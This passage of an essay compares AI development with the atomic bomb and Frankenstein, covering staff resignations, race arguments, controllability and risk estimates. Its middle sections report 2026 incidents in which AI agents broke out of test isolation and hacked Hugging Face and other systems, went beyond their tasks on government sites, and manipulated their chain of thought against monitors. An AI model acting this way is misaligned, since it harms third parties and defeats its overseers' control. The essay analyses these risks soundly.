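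Coxon may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, which appeared within a week, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

The best argument for staying is that insiders can change what a company does. Amodei makes it at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that a careful company at the front leads the others to follow. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. He also reports that the outside evaluators have started work.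 He still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The evaluators are a real change, and neither Szilard nor Franck got anything comparable. But Amodei gives no figures for his claim about recruits, which supports his own strategy. Because he runs the company, a junior researcher can learn little from his experience about how much staying would achieve, just as Oppenheimer's seat on the panel did nothing for the research assistants who signed in Chicago. On 28 August, about a month after the employees' statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

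People's own accounts won't settle how much influence they have, because they tend to stay if they think they have some and leave if they don't. A company shelving a valuable model because its staff objected would be better evidence. The closest example in Mills's report is a delay to the early training of a recent Anthropic model. A spokesperson said the company had wanted more time for security, but didn't say whether any staff had demanded it.

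## Does it excuse a builder that someone else would have built it?

Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, told the New York Times in May 2023 that a part of him regretted his life's work on neural networks. He found it hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He probably didn't expect this defence to convince everybody, since he called it an excuse himself.

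Hinton used to give a different answer. When people asked why he worked on something that could be dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer and say that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He no longer says that, according to the newspaper account that McNicoll relays in *Geoffrey Hinton*. Oppenheimer's line explains why a scientist would want to do the work, but it doesn't show that doing it was harmless, which the usual excuse tries to show.

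### Oppenheimer's remark

In April 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that when people see something technically sweet, they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He was talking about the hydrogen bomb. His committee had advised against making one in October 1949, but by early 1951 the technical picture looked much better, and he said he couldn't imagine the committee taking the same tone if it had known this in 1949. He added that the same had happened with the atomic bomb, and that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it.

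He called this his "judgement in these things", so he may have been defending the habit as well as describing it. Either way, it is bad advice for anyone who wants a say in the outcome, because the physicists had the most influence before the bomb worked.

### The argument in steps

Hinton's excuse is a form of the replaceability argument. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone just as able will do it.
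2. So the result will be the same whether or not I refuse.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the result worse.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to do the work.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons, although he agrees that his country would be better off without such research. Glover pointed out that if this excuse works, it excuses almost any wicked job, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But he also thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

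Glover didn't think it helped to give the usual reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Following another philosopher, David Lyons, he pointed out that the question has to describe the case fully, by asking what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it. Apparently nothing would change, as the scientist had claimed.

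Glover preferred to examine step 2 more closely. A scientist who turns the job down can do something useful instead, while his replacement might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may slightly change what his colleagues regard as respectable work, and it leaves him free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, just as each person who sells a falling currency gives the next a reason to sell. Glover called such effects spirals. He admitted that these benefits might not outweigh the reasons for taking the job. For example, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might influence nobody by refusing.

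Hinton is very well known, and the claim that someone else would have done the same work is doubtful in his case too. He kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field had given up on them, so a replacement might have taken a long time to appear. The excuse is therefore weaker for a pioneer like him than for a competent employee.

Other people reject step 3 because they think it matters who does a wrong thing, even if it will happen anyway. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was suspicious of it because people who refuse to do wrong themselves often leave someone else to suffer the consequences. In an example he took from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, soldiers will shoot all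 twenty.

But that objection fails against someone who refuses a job that another person will do just as well. If step 2 is true, the refusal leaves nobody else worse off. The argument therefore removes one reason against taking the job but gives the scientist no reason to take it. Whatever attracts him to the job, such as the salary or an interesting problem, has to justify the choice by itself.

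The argument is even weaker as a defence against blame for something already done. No court would acquit a hired killer because his employer would otherwise have hired someone else.

### One resignation and two hundred

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 equally productive employees and needs three months to replace anyone who leaves. If one person resigns, the company loses a thousandth of its work during those three months, which delays its next system by about two hours. If 200 people resign together, it loses a fifth of its work over the same period, and the delay is about 18 days.

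Glover's argument against rounding small harms down to nothing applies to the two hours. In his example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers lose their whole lunch again, but each bandit can say that he has done no noticeable harm to anyone, because nobody would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm.

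By the same reasoning, each of the 200 who resign can take credit for a two-hundredth of an 18-day delay. Glover was less sure about a tiny contribution when nobody else contributes and the total is never noticeable, but he was inclined to count it as zero. A lone resignation might then be worth nothing, even though it would be worth something if 199 colleagues left too.

An employee who stays can say that the company would have replaced her by the spring. The 200 can't say this so easily as a group, because the company would have to find 200 newcomers. Everyone in the world who could do the work can't say it at all as a group, because nobody would be left to replace them. Each person's excuse depends on other people's willingness to carry on, and many of them may be relying on the same excuse. So an employee who thinks the project is harmful has a reason to find out what her colleagues think,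 as Szilard did with his petition, before deciding that she can't change anything.

The arithmetic assumes that the delay grows in proportion to the number who leave, which is unlikely for several reasons:

- A few employees may know things that nobody else at the company knows, and losing one of them could cost months.
- Two hundred vacancies are harder to fill than one, and some of the people who would have trained the newcomers have gone. The real delay could be much longer than 18 days.
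- The company might move people over from less urgent projects, in which case a single resignation could delay nothing.
- Anyone who leaves for a rival speeds up the rival.

The calculation also treats every day of delay as equally valuable. Two extra weeks could matter a great deal if the company spent them testing a dangerous system, but very little if it spent them recruiting. The replacements may also be less careful than the people who left. That is a better argument for staying than replaceability, because it depends on the employee making a difference.

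### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener withheld information even though he accepted that someone else would supply it. According to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, his wartime research included a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for a government committee. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter published in the Atlantic Monthly.

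Wiener told the man he could try the government, which owned the paper and could supply it if it wanted to, so Wiener could "only protest *pro forma*". He argued that guided missiles had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that they did not protect civilians at home. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that handing over scientific information was not always innocent. He thought the atomic scientists' experience showed that such work ends up giving unlimited power to the people a scientist least trusts with it.

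Wiener also said he didn't expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This was a bigger commitment than withholding an old paper that the government already had, because nobody could get his future work from existing files.

Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper Labor Action, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use. He thought critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had won the argument with more consistent logic. They would be right if the only issue were whether one engineer got one paper. But Wiener was glad the paper was hard to find, because this gave him an occasion to raise the question in public. He also wanted other scientists to see the letter so that they could decide for themselves before they received similar requests.

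This is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind, and it is strongest when the person is famous, like Glover's own example, Bertrand Russell. Wiener was one of the best-known mathematicians in the country, and his professorship didn't depend on the aircraft industry. Engineers built guided missiles despite his refusal, and nobody knows how many others it caused to hesitate.

### The race against a German bomb

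The argument changes when the "someone else" is an enemy. A builder in a race claims that refusing would make things worse, not just make no difference, because the enemy would build it first. Many physicists joined the bomb project for this reason, which was a good reason in 1942.

Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, traces how the fear of a German bomb grew and faded. It peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton warned in a memo that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for a faster American programme. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

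By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that German work on an atomic bomb was making no real progress. General Groves answered in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while definite possibilities remained. Stimson told a few congressmen in February that the United States was probably in a race, and in June he told some of the same men that it *had been* in one. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an Allied mission that followed the troops to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves doesn't seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

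Groves was being cautious, and a German bomb would have been terrible. But it is hard to prove that a hidden project doesn't exist, so his standard allowed the work to continue until Allied troops had dismantled the German programme. By then the American bomb was nearly ready, and the target was Japan. As Wellerstein points out, a project begun to deter a German bomb had become a way to strike first at a country without nuclear weapons. The change was gradual, so the scientists never reached a point where they clearly had to choose whether to continue for the new purpose.

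Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, did choose. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes him as saying he never imagined using it, even against the Germans. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies who were losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, called this a disagreeable shock.

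Rotblat still stayed until the end of 1944. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him explaining that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned late that year that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. A writer in The New York Review of Books who exchanged emails with him reported that he decided to leave because of this news, not Groves's remark. Wellerstein mentions that a biographer has suggested other factors as well, so the decision may have been less simple than Rotblat later made it sound.

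Before Rotblat left, security officers produced a thick dossier that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that parts of it were invented, and the head of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. His cover story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Because of this secrecy, his refusal had none of the public effect of Wiener's letter, at least until he could talk about it. He later moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

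Rotblat also asked why other scientists who had joined because of Germany didn't leave too. The most common answer was that they were curious whether their calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Oppenheimer described almost exactly this habit in 1954. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no scruples and were content to let others decide. He was recalling, some forty years later, people who had made a different choice from his, so he may have been unfair to some of them.

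Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work at Los Alamos continued without a pause. According to SparkNotes, Oppenheimer remembered this as the period when the physicists worked hardest. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but it was a new reason that needed its own defence, because the fear of losing a race to Hitler no longer applied.

Rotblat wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their moral ideas once a war starts.

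### The race to build AI

The AI version of the argument is that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so a careful developer should build it before a reckless one does. Altman made an early version of this argument in a 2015 email to Musk, saying he wanted someone other than Google to build such AI first.

The best case for this view starts with falling costs. In a Windows on Theory post on Rhodes's book, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that an advance goes from impossible to inevitable as it gets cheaper. After the discovery of fission in 1938, scientists in at least six countries realised that a bomb might be possible. Barak thinks that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries. He expects a pause in AI to have similarly little effect in the long run, except that several companies or countries might reach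 the same point at about the same time. But he thinks the choices of whoever is first can matter a great deal. Nothing guaranteed that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons 75 years after Hiroshima, or that none of them would have used one in war since 1945.

An essay in Wisdom of Crowds adds that a developer who holds back loses money to competitors, and that even if the leading laboratories all stopped, the basic method behind today's language models would still be available to others. Its author describes the trap as a growing knowledge that "we should not make what we can't not make". AI developers also know they have rivals, whereas Compton had to guess what the Germans were doing.

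If someone else had built the bomb several years later, the result would have been different. The war would have been over, and the United States would not have dropped it on Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Defenders of the bombings reply that an invasion of Japan would have killed even more people. Either way, who died depended on when the bomb was ready. A few years might matter as much with AI, if researchers used them to learn how to control the systems they were building.

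Racing can also produce the rival it was supposed to beat. Stalin had approved a Soviet bomb project in 1942, but Barak notes that he massively increased its resources after Hiroshima, and that details stolen from the Americans probably saved the Soviets two years. The claim that someone else would build the bomb became truer because the Americans had built it. This is one of Glover's spirals, in the harmful direction. Oppenheimer seems to have seen the hydrogen bomb this way. In the testimony that included his remark about technical sweetness, he said the world would have been somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided developing such weapons.

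Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a reply to an official call for one, objects that the German threat had largely passed by the time the bomb project gathered speed. That is roughly true in hindsight, but the Allies couldn't have known it in 1942, and betting on it would have been reckless. The article is more persuasive on what the winner of an AI race would gain. The winner of the race for the bomb got a weapon that did what its owner wanted, but a developer that can't control its system would only be the first to have an accident. So the race argument can justify a developer only if it is likely to keep control of its system, and being a little more careful than the company in second place isn't enough.

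A builder who makes this argument also ought to drop it when the facts change. Rotblat could name the fact that would make him leave, and he left when he learned it. A developer who says it is building AI only because of a rival could likewise announce in advance that it will stop if, for example, the rival accepts limits that outsiders can check. If the developer demands the kind of certainty that Groves wanted, it may never have to stop. Amodei's condition for stopping, a belief that nobody could build AI safely, concerns the technology, so it would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals.

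## Is an AI system more like a bomb or like Frankenstein's creature?

Winning a race to build something powerful helps only if the winner can control it. The Americans had good reason to expect this of the atomic bomb, which would do nothing until a crew armed and dropped it. Victor had no such hold over his creature, who was gone by the next day. An AI system is like the bomb in some ways and like the creature in others, depending on which kind of control one has in mind:

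| Kind of control | Atomic bomb | Victor's creature | AI system in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is built | A government decides, if it has the uranium or plutonium | Victor decides alone | A few companies decide, if they can get the chips |
| How it behaves | Engineers can predict it | He learns, and Victor can't correct him | It learns, and developers can partly predict and correct it |
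| How it is used | Governments decide | He acts for himself | Customers decide, within the developer's limits, but the system makes some choices |
| How far it spreads | Slowly, because every bomb needs scarce material | Not at all without a mate | Very fast, if someone publishes or steals the files |

### How each one gets its behaviour

The Manhattan Project's physicists knew why the bomb should explode before they built it. In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina point out that the project could rely on about half a century of atomic physics. The remaining problems, such as separating enough uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, were very hard but clear, and the Trinity test left no doubt that the bomb worked. Martin and Halina argue that AI researchers have no comparable principles of intelligence and can't agree on how they would recognize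 a machine with general intelligence if they built one.

Developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour in advance. Starting with a huge set of adjustable numbers, they repeatedly give the model some text to continue or a task to attempt, score the result, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They choose the material and the scoring, but they have to find out afterwards what habits the model has picked up. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the result "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind*. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a model's overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand".

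A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), objects that calling a model "grown" is a way of passing on responsibility, since people choose the data and the scoring rule and can switch the training off. People do control those things, but that doesn't make the word wrong. A dog breeder doesn't design a dog's nervous system and may be surprised by a puppy's temper, but we still hold the breeder responsible for selling a dangerous dog. Similarly, the word "grown" describes how well a developer can predict a model and leaves open who is responsible for it.

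In this respect a model is much closer to the creature than to the bomb. Victor chose the creature's height, limbs and hair, but the creature learned his conduct from the De Lacey family, three books and the people who threw stones at him. Victor could at least have learned a good deal about the creature by asking him, because he has recognizably human motives and explains them at length. In a passage quoted in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, Pachocki warns that machine intelligence "is not directly comparable to human intelligence" and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a model is.

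A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is the closest equivalent to the creature's speech on the glacier. OpenAI reads it for signs of trouble, but Pachocki concedes that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Fortune (2026) also reports that other research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, has found that a chain of thought doesn't always show a model's real goals. A developer who reads the chain of thought carefully may therefore still know less about its system than Victor would have known about the creature after one honest conversation.

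A bomb also acts for only a fraction of a second. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can work for hours or days and run into situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. When OpenAI's staff tried it, they saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. The tests had presumably been too short. Similarly, a visitor who spent an evening with Victor's creature in his first week would have learned little about what he would do over the following year.

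### The incidents and pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities.

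The agents were trying to get the answer to a problem they had been set, according to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了*, a Chinese summary of Pachocki's essay. Nobody aimed them at Hugging Face, as a crew aims a bomb, and they had no grievance against it, as Frankenstein's creature had against his maker. They were more like Goethe's enchanted broom, which floods the house by carrying out an order to fetch water.

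OpenAI then paused some of its training. Victor could not stop what he had started, and no one can after dropping a bomb. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it did this because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a coming model, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks.

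OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came after the company's agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they found information that was already public and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again in future. The second pause lasted until 1 October. Later that month, the company ended internet access for the training of its most advanced models, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

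Loss of control here means that a system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't promptly stop or correct it. The July incident clearly fits the first half of this definition. Whether it fits the second half depends on what "promptly" means, since OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. Norbert Wiener's factory owner also didn't know when to stop. Under OpenAI's August rules, its monitoring system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give that order might take an hour.

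OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers. Victor had nothing like it, and this is probably the largest difference in the developers' favour. While a model runs on its maker's own machines, the maker can watch it, retrain it or turn it off. In the Chinese commentary on Pachocki, the preferred comparison is an old story from the *Liezi*, in which the craftsman Yanshi simply takes his puppet apart, rather than the Western tradition of creations that turn on their makers. It is a good story for a developer to keep in mind, but Yanshi had the puppet in front of him, and a developer may not have that kind of access to a model running on someone else's machines.

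Some people don't believe OpenAI's account, or at least don't trust its reasons for giving it. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who sees a pattern in the company's announcements: "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is." In 2019 OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and Microsoft later invested a billion dollars in the company.

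OpenAI has a motive to exaggerate, but the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim, supported the story and had less to gain from it. More evidence arrived after Wilkins wrote in July. The Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies whose information OpenAI's agents had gathered, said publicly of the September disclosures that no private information was involved. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI also says its new security work caused great expense and delay, which would make pausing a costly way to advertise.

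Some of the 2026 incidents began with ordinary human mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models, which also gained unauthorised access during tests, had internet access only because someone had given it to them by accident. Meta blamed a faulty setup by an outside testing company when one of its models hacked another organization's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Critics who think that talk of rogue machines hides the role of their owners can fairly point to these cases. But the consequences of such mistakes also depend heavily on what the system does with its access, and before 2026 most software connected to the internet by accident would have done nothing with it.

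### Building, copying and selling

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find one helpful similarity between AI and nuclear weapons: both need scarce physical resources. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips. When they wrote, the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. A government that wants to know who could build the next powerful model can therefore start by finding out who has the chips, much as it would look for enrichment plants. Victor Frankenstein needed no such scarce resources, since he made his creature in a rented room with remains taken from graves.

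Once an AI system has been built, it is mostly unlike a bomb. Moving a reactor or a set of centrifuges to another country takes lorries, ships and experts, which intelligence agencies can watch for. A trained model is a set of files. If its developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy, and Klyman and Piliero add that a little more training easily and cheaply removes the usual safeguards. The developer can't pause or correct those copies. OpenAI's control over its models in August and September depended entirely on keeping them on its own computers.

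Victor's fear in Orkney that his creatures would multiply fits AI better than the bomb. Bombs don't multiply, and the creature couldn't without a mate, but an AI model multiplies whenever someone copies it. AI systems have also begun to help build their successors, whereas Victor worked on the mate alone. According to The AI Downside, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human, though people still decide what to build.

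Controlling how AI is used is difficult for a different reason. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military purposes. A power station can run on fuel that is useless for a bomb, so a country can accept the fuel and agree not to enrich uranium itself. An AI model can't be limited to peaceful uses in the same way. A system that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes a firm's emails can write propaganda. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, but that requires judging what each customer intends, while an inspector at a power station doesn't need to know what the electricity is for.

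Klyman and Piliero also note differences in who builds AI and who builds nuclear weapons. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. AI is still a private industry in 2026, but their remark that it isn't highly regulated needs some qualification. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic faced a federal review of their models, though the review was voluntary and nobody had published the details. They also observe that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not yet caused mass deaths, which is still true. Another difference they note is that AI's advantages don't level off. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, whereas a company with the best model still has a reason to want a better one.

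Martin and Halina's list has held up less well. In 2019 they thought the Manhattan Project's budget set it apart, because it had cost $2 billion, about $30 billion in modern money, and no AI programme was near that. The leading companies now spend several times as much in a year. Martin and Halina also thought that people working on AI lacked the urgency that the physicists had felt because they feared Hitler. AI developers now feel much of that urgency because they fear China and one another, whether or not the fear is justified. In September President Trump refused to slow the industry down because, he said, the United States was "leading China by a lot".

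Martin and Halina's best argument was that a crash programme would be a risky investment because nobody understood the field's principles. Companies invested anyway, and the models became far more capable without anyone working out those principles. Martin and Halina were right about the ignorance, but it has hindered safety more than progress. AI developers now work roughly by building systems by accident and studying them afterwards, which Los Alamos could hardly have done with a bomb.

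They concede that AI closely resembles the bomb in one respect, since the experts who built the bomb did not control how others used it. Otherwise they prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal, began in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than a nuclear explosion, meaning the slow and uncertain disruption of the climate and food supply that might follow a war. Both comparisons are useful reminders that AI could do great harm without any single dramatic event. But neither accounts for AI agents, which, unlike a power grid, can search for the answers to the tests used to evaluate them.

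The grid comparison does capture that people pay for AI every month. Selling a system gives its maker knowledge that the builders of the bomb never had, because millions of customers find faults quickly and complain about them. It also gives the maker a reason to keep the system on sale, whereas Victor had no shareholders to persuade when he stopped work on the mate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still releasing models and heading for stock market listings.

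### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the war some of the physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. At very high temperatures the nuclei of light atoms can collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and this heated the air next to them to the same temperature, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton calling this "the ultimate catastrophe". He thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance.

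Edward Teller asked Emil Konopinski, another physicist at Los Alamos, to work on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski showed this to be "incredibly impossible" (quoted in Today I Found Out, *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret paper in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test.

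They imagined a region of air that a bomb has already heated, and compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air. Meanwhile, the air loses energy, mainly because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the surrounding air as light does through a window. The authors called the ratio between the two the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

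If the factor is 5, the air loses five units of energy for every unit that fusion supplies, so it cools and the reaction dies out. If the factor falls below 1, the air heats itself and the reaction can spread. The task was to find out whether the factor could fall below 1 at any temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so for its most pessimistic estimate "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumed that every collision between them caused a reaction. This gave nitrogen an effective target area of about 2 barns (a barn is the tiny unit physicists use for such areas). The highest figures from experiments that fired other particles at nitrogen were only about an eighth of a barn.

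Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, which the paper called disquieting. At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, about as big as a three-storey house, and nobody was planning one. Even with such a bomb, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy. The small margin was reassuring because it came from assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and because this extra energy loss was a second safeguard.

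They ended by saying that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, and that further work was highly desirable. Teller had admitted in 1945 that the risk was greater at the time of the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea, thought even the best minds couldn't imagine everything that might happen in such new territory. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory re-examined the problem and found that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. The oceans could burn only if they contained about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

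### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students propose that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", which *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* defines as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name comes from a 1959 interview in which Compton said he had approved the bomb test after the odds of a runaway reaction were calculated at slightly below one in three million. Tegmark wants a percentage from each company because, as PC Gamer quotes him, it isn't enough to say "we feel good about it".

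The 1946 paper gives a ratio of energies, not odds like Compton's. If the ratio is right, the air won't burn, however many bombs go off. The only remaining probability is the chance that the physicists made a mistake or overlooked something, and nobody can calculate that chance from physics. So Compton's one in three million, if he remembered it correctly, at best measured how much he trusted the argument.

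Estimates of the danger from AI rest on hardly any calculation. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's work put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90 per cent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The two men are estimating different things, so both could be right. But a colleague who doubted Konopinski could have checked his sums or measured nitrogen, whereas nobody can settle a disagreement between Tegmark and Hubinger that way.

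Part of the trouble is that AI has no agreed worst case. Konopinski and his colleagues could make the most pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen because the size of the nucleus limited how bad it could be. It is hard to say what the equivalent limit would be on a model's ability to deceive people or to speed up the building of the next model. Forecasters who assume the worst about AI end up predicting disaster, and those who assume anything milder have to justify the choice.

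The physicists' theory also covered bombs that nobody had built yet, because nitrogen nuclei follow the same laws in a large explosion as in a small one. According to the Chinese summary of Pachocki's essay, he concedes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's intelligence generalises, that is, how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Developers may therefore learn little about next year's model from a result on this year's. Unlike nitrogen, a model might also learn from being measured or act differently during a test.

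A forum post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, argues that for at least some parts of a system's design, a theory will have to work on the first attempt that matters. The same was true at Trinity, where nobody could use trial and error to find out whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But the people at Trinity had a theory that had already worked on many smaller things.

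Tegmark might reply that a poor estimate is better than none, and that companies forced to publish one would have to show their assumptions. He also hopes that if several companies agree on a figure, it will create political pressure to act. That is reasonable, but a company that can choose its assumptions can probably choose its percentage too, and readers would remember the percentage rather than the assumptions. The 1946 paper was useful because it laid out an argument that other physicists could challenge.

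OpenAI has described something closer to that. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence of the kind that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. It published the paper on 28 September, in the middle of its second pause, which ended three days later.

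## Who should decide how the invention is used?

Even a rigorous safety case showing that an AI system does what its operators ask wouldn't settle who should operate it or what they may ask it to do. The bomb worked as designed, and people still disagree about whether Truman should have used it and whether the scientists deserved more say. In 2026 the US government quarrelled with one of its AI suppliers over who sets the terms of use, and commentators drew opposite lessons from the story of the bomb.

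### Anthropic's two exceptions

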